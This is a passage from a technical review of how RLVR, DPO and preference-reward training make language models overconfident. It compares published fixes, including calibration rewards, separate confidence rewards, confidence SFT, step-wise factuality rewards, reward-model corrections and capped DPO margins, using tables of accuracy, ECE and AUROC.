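If a training objective makes a model overconfident, changing only that objective should remove the overconfidence. In theory, DPO causes overconfidence because its margin is uncapped, so a drop in overconfidence after capping the margin would be good evidence for the theory. Adding a reward for good calibration is a weaker test, because it could also correct overconfidence that the model had before that training stage. It can still show that the stage doesn't have to produce overconfident models.

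### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a calibration term to the right-or-wrong reward used in RLVR. The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and 0.75 at a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence and 0 at a confidence of zero. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

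$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

Whichever answer the model gives, the best confidence to state is $q = p$, which earns it $p^2$ on average. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If three candidate answers have chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right, the model earns an average of 0.16, 0.12 or 0.06 by giving one of them with honest confidence. If it gives the first answer with full confidence, the best policy under plain RLVR, it earns −0.20 on average.

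The reward needs both terms because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

The logarithmic penalty would bring this problem back even with the correctness term. An honest model whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right would score $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.27 at $p = 0.4$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, which is higher whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Multiplying the correctness term by five lowers that threshold to about 0.02, but no finite weight removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded score that favours true probabilities can replace the Brier score, given enough weight on correctness.

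### What changed on and off the training task

Damani and colleagues ran GRPO on the Qwen2.5-7B base model, without SFT or a KL penalty. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

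| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Measured by expected calibration error (ECE), ordinary RLVR hurt calibration only on tasks other than HotpotQA, the training task. But on HotpotQA and the other tasks alike, accuracy and ECE add up to about 93% for the base model and 100% for the RLVR model. The RLVR model evidently stated nearly 100% confidence in all its answers. On HotpotQA, its accuracy had risen by 23 points, which more than offset the extra confidence. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence increased the calibration error.

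A second set of runs on mathematics problems showed the same pattern. ECE on mathematics was 0.39 for the base model, 0.26 after RLVR and 0.10 with the calibration reward. On other tasks, it was 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25, respectively.

Unlike the four GRPO studies compared earlier, these runs start from a model that has only been pretrained. But that model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, so the runs don't show what RLVR does to a well-calibrated model.

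The two models also differ in more than their reward. Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for its confidence only at test time, whereas the calibration-trained model stated its confidence throughout training, after writing an analysis of its uncertainty. They tested part of this difference by changing the prompts. With the same analysis prompt, the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the calibration-trained model's ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, so the prompt explains little of the gap. The study doesn't include a model that stated its confidence throughout training but was rewarded only for correctness, which would isolate the effect of the new reward term.

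Some overconfidence remained after training with the new reward. Damani and colleagues collected the different answers a model gave to one question and added up its average confidence in each. When only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. The total stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA. On other datasets it exceeded 1, but by less than the RLVR model's total did.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

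Ma and colleagues argue from their theory of conflicting gradients that a single combined reward must sacrifice accuracy. Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives each response two rewards. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive an advantage based only on correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence receive another, based on

$$R_c = -\bigl|\,q - \bigl(\lambda \bar z + (1-\lambda) z\bigr)\bigr|$$

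Here $\bar z$ is the fraction of correct answers in the group of attempts at the same problem, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that fraction relative to the result of the individual attempt.

On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained this way had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Training it with Damani and colleagues' reward gave 56.5% and 0.139. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from their own method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

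The combined reward could reduce accuracy on hard problems because a right answer earns little more than a wrong one when the model states low confidence. At a given confidence $q$, the difference is $2q$. If the model states 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, and chance variation in the stated confidence may obscure it. Consistent with this, accuracy fell most on hard tests. On AIME24, it was 32.8% with the combined reward and 40.0% for the GRPO model when that model also had to state a confidence. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems.

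Other results don't suggest that the trade-off is necessary. In Damani and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by less than a point on either training task. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B on the dataset that Ma and colleagues used, and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 64.2% with plain RLVR, 65.3% with the combined reward and 64.7% with separate rewards. Their study and Ma and colleagues' used different training frameworks and tests, and either difference could explain why the results disagree.

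Separate rewards also don't guarantee honest confidence. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to calibrated confidence if the penalty favours true probabilities, but their reward uses the absolute difference between stated confidence and a target, which doesn't favour them. Suppose five of eight attempts are right, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The target is 0.81 for each right attempt and 0.31 for each wrong one. Because most attempts are right, the model minimises the average difference by always stating 0.81, although its chance of being right is only about 0.63.

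Using only the group's share as the target would remove that bias on the training problems. But it gave a worse ECE (0.209) on the tests, so some other effect must matter more on new problems.

### Confidence values the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses a model samples. Wang and colleagues drew ten responses per training question from Qwen3-8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. If a model almost never outputs a confidence of 0.3, training has few chances to reinforce it, even on hard problems where it would receive a higher reward.

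They express this with the update rule for a model that chooses among a fixed set of confidence values. If it states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns $u_i$ on average and the overall average is $J$, then one step of plain reward maximisation changes the score of $c_i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its average Brier reward is −0.63 when it states a confidence of 0.95 and −0.21 when it states 0.30. If it states 0.30 on half of its attempts and 0.95 on the rest, the training push towards 0.30 is 0.106. If it states 0.30 on only 1% of attempts, the push is 0.004, about 25 times weaker. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can offset some of this, but it can't reinforce a confidence value that never appears in the group.

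Training with the combined reward left confidence bunched at a few high values. The share of problems solved fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, but average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

To widen the range, Wang and colleagues add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns what confidence to state from all of these examples, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

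| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Confidence SFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Combined reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Confidence SFT, then combined reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
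| Separate rewards | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| Confidence SFT, then separate rewards | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

The RLVR row shows the same pattern that Damani and colleagues found, in a model that had already been tuned. Calibration error falls slightly on the kind of task used in training and rises on other kinds of task.

The extra SFT helped with both kinds of reward, and with three other methods Wang and colleagues tried. Their explanation may be too strong. They report that AUROC didn't improve while they trained with the combined reward alone, but in their final results it rose from 0.719 to 0.824 on mathematics. The model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones despite its narrow starting range, though less well than it could have.

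In the SFT-only row, training on suitable confidence targets lowered ECE on mathematics as much as the combined reward did. Since either objective can correct miscalibration, a successful correction doesn't show which objective caused the problem.

Damani and colleagues trained their mathematics model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before applying their reward. This SFT lowered accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. Wang and colleagues avoided such a loss, perhaps because their model generated all of its training text.

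### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

Even with a reward for honest confidence, RLVR still reinforces false statements in the reasoning whenever the final answer is right. Li and Ng change this part of the objective with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which splits the reasoning into sentences and uses a checking model to compare each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer.

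The method also changes the advantage for individual sentences. If a response has an advantage of +2.65, a contradicted sentence in it gets −2.65, so training makes that sentence less likely while reinforcing the rest. In a response with a negative advantage, a supported sentence gets a positive advantage.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the share of truthful or correct responses before and after training.

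| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% |

These gains reflect both the new reward and the training on factual questions itself. HaluEval's question-answering part is built from HotpotQA, which also supplied some of the training questions, so the gain there may partly reflect familiarity. For the Qwen base model, Li and Ng also ran plain GRPO on the same data, and GRPO with the factuality score added to the reward but no sentence-level changes. The full method scored higher than either on HaluEval and a mathematics test throughout training. This supports the idea that rewarding only the final answer allows avoidable errors, at least where a checker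 has reliable passages to compare answers against.

### Correcting the preference reward

Leng and colleagues test a more specific explanation of overconfidence after preference tuning, that reward models favour high stated confidence whether or not the answer is good. They include a control that Damani and colleagues lack, a PPO run that asks the model for its confidence but keeps the original reward model. This run differs from the corrected runs mainly in the reward.

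They correct the reward in two ways. One continues training the reward model on pairs in which the same answer carries different confidence scores. For a good answer the high score should win, and for a bad answer the low one should. The other correction leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the answer itself, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards:

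$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 above the average, stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 below the average, stating 0.9 subtracts 0.8 and stating 0.1 adds 0.8.

Leng and colleagues also extend DPO with the same kind of confidence pairs. The table shows their results, averaged over six datasets, for models answering without a chain of thought.

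| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with confidence requests, original reward | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with the retrained reward model | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with the adjusted reward | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 55.7% | 0.395 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | Further ordinary DPO | 56.4% | 0.325 | 0.54 |
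| Mistral 7B | Further DPO with confidence pairs | 56.4% | 0.264 | 0.61 |

For Llama, both corrections lowered calibration error without much change in accuracy. With DPO, just over half of the drop in ECE, from 0.395 to 0.325, came from further training on ordinary pairs of better and worse answers. Only the rest can be credited to the confidence pairs, although they account for all of the gain in AUROC.

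Large errors remain after the corrections. Llama's accuracy plus ECE is at most 92%, so its average stated confidence has fallen from nearly 100%, but it still gets almost half of the questions wrong. The SFT version already stated about 94% confidence, so reward bias explains only the last few points of this model's overconfidence.

We also can't expect the corrections to produce accurate confidence percentages. The adjusted reward is linear in $s$, so it is highest when the model states 1 for every above-average answer and 0 for every other one. The retrained reward model learns only which of two responses should score higher, not how high the stated confidence should be. For Mistral, PPO with the retrained reward model lowered ECE from 0.411 to 0.327, but AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52. Its stated confidence moved closer to its overall accuracy but became no better at separating correct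 answers from incorrect ones.

### A ceiling on the DPO margin

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows. Huang and colleagues test whether this causes confident errors by putting a ceiling on the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(m, M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\ln|V|}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's predictions and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair's margin reaches the ceiling $M$, that pair no longer affects training, and this happens at a smaller margin when the reference model is less certain. For Mistral 7B, whose vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, the ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and about 2.8 at an entropy of 3.

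They trained Mistral 7B Instruct for ten passes over about 3,000 preference pairs and tested it on the same 22,267 factual questions as in their checkpoint series. A confident error is again a wrong answer with a geometric-mean probability of at least 0.95.

| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | ECE, ordinary | ECE, bounded | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, bounded |
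|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The main result, a 35.3% reduction in confident errors, comes from the eighth pass. Developers rarely run DPO for that long on so few pairs. After one pass, the ceiling removed 2.4% of the errors in this model and at most 10.8% in any of the four models tested. Two of the paper's tables also give different counts for the intermediate passes, though their counts for passes 1, 8 and 10 match.

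The long run still helps test the mechanism, because the two objectives differ only in the ceiling. Confident errors rose by almost half between the first and eighth passes under ordinary DPO, but stayed roughly constant with the ceiling. Qwen3-8B serves as a check because its margins didn't grow out of control under ordinary DPO, and the ceiling made almost no difference for this model.

Most confident errors remain, however. The Instruct model already made 1,615 of them before this experiment, so the ceiling mainly stopped DPO from adding more. Huang and colleagues call the Instruct model the "base" checkpoint, but the pretrained Mistral 7B made only 97 confident errors in their main comparison. Nearly all of the bounded model's confident errors therefore came from Mistral's own tuning, which the experiment did not change.

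ECE also kept rising with the ceiling in place, from 0.279 to 0.363, while accuracy stayed at 47.6% and the number of confident errors fell slightly. The model must have become more confident in answers that stayed below the 0.95 threshold. Unbounded margins can explain why very long DPO runs push wrong answers above that threshold, but some other part of the training was making the model overconfident.

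### Whether tuning hides uncertainty or destroys it

A tuned model that states high confidence in everything may still contain information about which answers are doubtful. If it does, a developer can recover calibration by measuring the confidence differently or rescaling it. If the model has lost that information, the developer has to get it from another source.

A temperature correction can help tell these cases apart. Suppose tuning sharpened the model's probabilities by cubing each one and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Two answers at 0.6 and 0.4 would become 0.77 and 0.23. A temperature of 3 takes the cube root of each probability and rescales, which restores the original values exactly. If one temperature corrects the confidence on many different questions, tuning probably sharpened the probabilities in a similar way.

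A fall in AUROC suggests instead that the model has lost information, because rescaling can't restore a ranking that tuning has scrambled. Temperature scaling could still improve the model's ECE by lowering its average confidence, so researchers should report AUROC alongside any improvement in ECE.

A low AUROC shows only that one measure of the model's confidence has lost information. Damani and colleagues measured their RLVR models' confidence using the stated percentage, the average probability of the answer's tokens, a linear probe of the last layer, and a separate classifier given the reasoning and the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each on the training task.

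| Reading | HotpotQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.78 |

On HotpotQA, the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36 with an accuracy of 63%, so their average probability was about 0.99. Small differences below 1 still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, so the probabilities contained hidden information about the model's uncertainty. On mathematics, the answer tokens were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect if they only copied the conclusion of the reasoning, but a classifier could still find clues in the text of the reasoning. The classifier was a second copy of the base model trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it may also have supplied some knowledge of its own.

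Huang and colleagues found signs of greater damage on factual questions. They measured semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing and high when they differ. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in tuned ones. When resampled, the tuned models repeated the same false name for 68.4% of their confident errors. Huang and colleagues describe resampling the confident errors in particular. If the AUROC also covers only confident answers, that selection would push it towards 0.5, which is chance level.

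The difference from HotpotQA may also come from the task. When a HotpotQA question is missing a paragraph, the prompt itself shows that evidence is lacking, but a question about an obscure person gives no such sign. Huang and colleagues also report that the middle layers held no trace of the right name when the model made a confident error. This shows that the model did not have the right answer internally, but not whether it had any internal sign of doubt.

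#### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Several repairs use the base model, whose token probabilities are usually better calibrated. They differ in whether they can do more than undo sharpening.

| Repair | Needs answers marked right or wrong | Can change which answers rank as most doubtful | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | No | Hardly | The tuned model |
| BaseCal | No | Yes | The tuned model and all or part of the base model |
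| Weight merging | Only to choose the mixture | Yes | One merged model |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | One retrained model |

DACA fits a temperature without using the right answers. It adjusts the tuned model's confidence to match the base model's, using only questions on which both models choose the same answer. For example, if these questions have two options and the base model gives its choice a probability of 0.70 while the tuned model gives 0.95, the temperature is about 3.5. Where the models disagree, the base model often has low confidence, while the tuned model may have learned the right answer. Including those questions would make the temperature too high and the tuned model underconfident. Because DACA fits a single temperature, it can correct the tuned model's confidence only to the extent that the problem is sharpened probabilities.

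BaseCal scores the tuned model's answer by the probability the base model assigns to it. This can restore a useful ranking of answers even if the tuned model has lost its own, so success wouldn't show that the tuned model kept the information needed for the ranking, only that the base model has it. A variant that needs less compute learns to translate the tuned model's internal state into the base model's. If it worked equally well on new questions, the information would have to be present in the tuned model's state. Both methods may underrate answers that tuning taught the model to get right. Rescoring can also fail after a long chain of thought, because the base model, like the tuned model, can copy the conclusion from the text.

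Merging averages a model's weights from before and after tuning, for instance 30% old and 70% new. If raising the old share improves calibration much faster than it lowers accuracy, a developer can remove much of the overconfidence and keep most of what tuning achieved. Merging can't show whether tuning hid the model's uncertainty or destroyed it, because the old weights may restore information that the tuned model had lost.

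Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the tuned model further on questions with known answers. It lowered calibration error more than temperature scaling did, so it corrected some of the error that rescaling had left. But the known answers could have either restored distinctions the model had lost or taught it ones it had never made, and the result doesn't show which.
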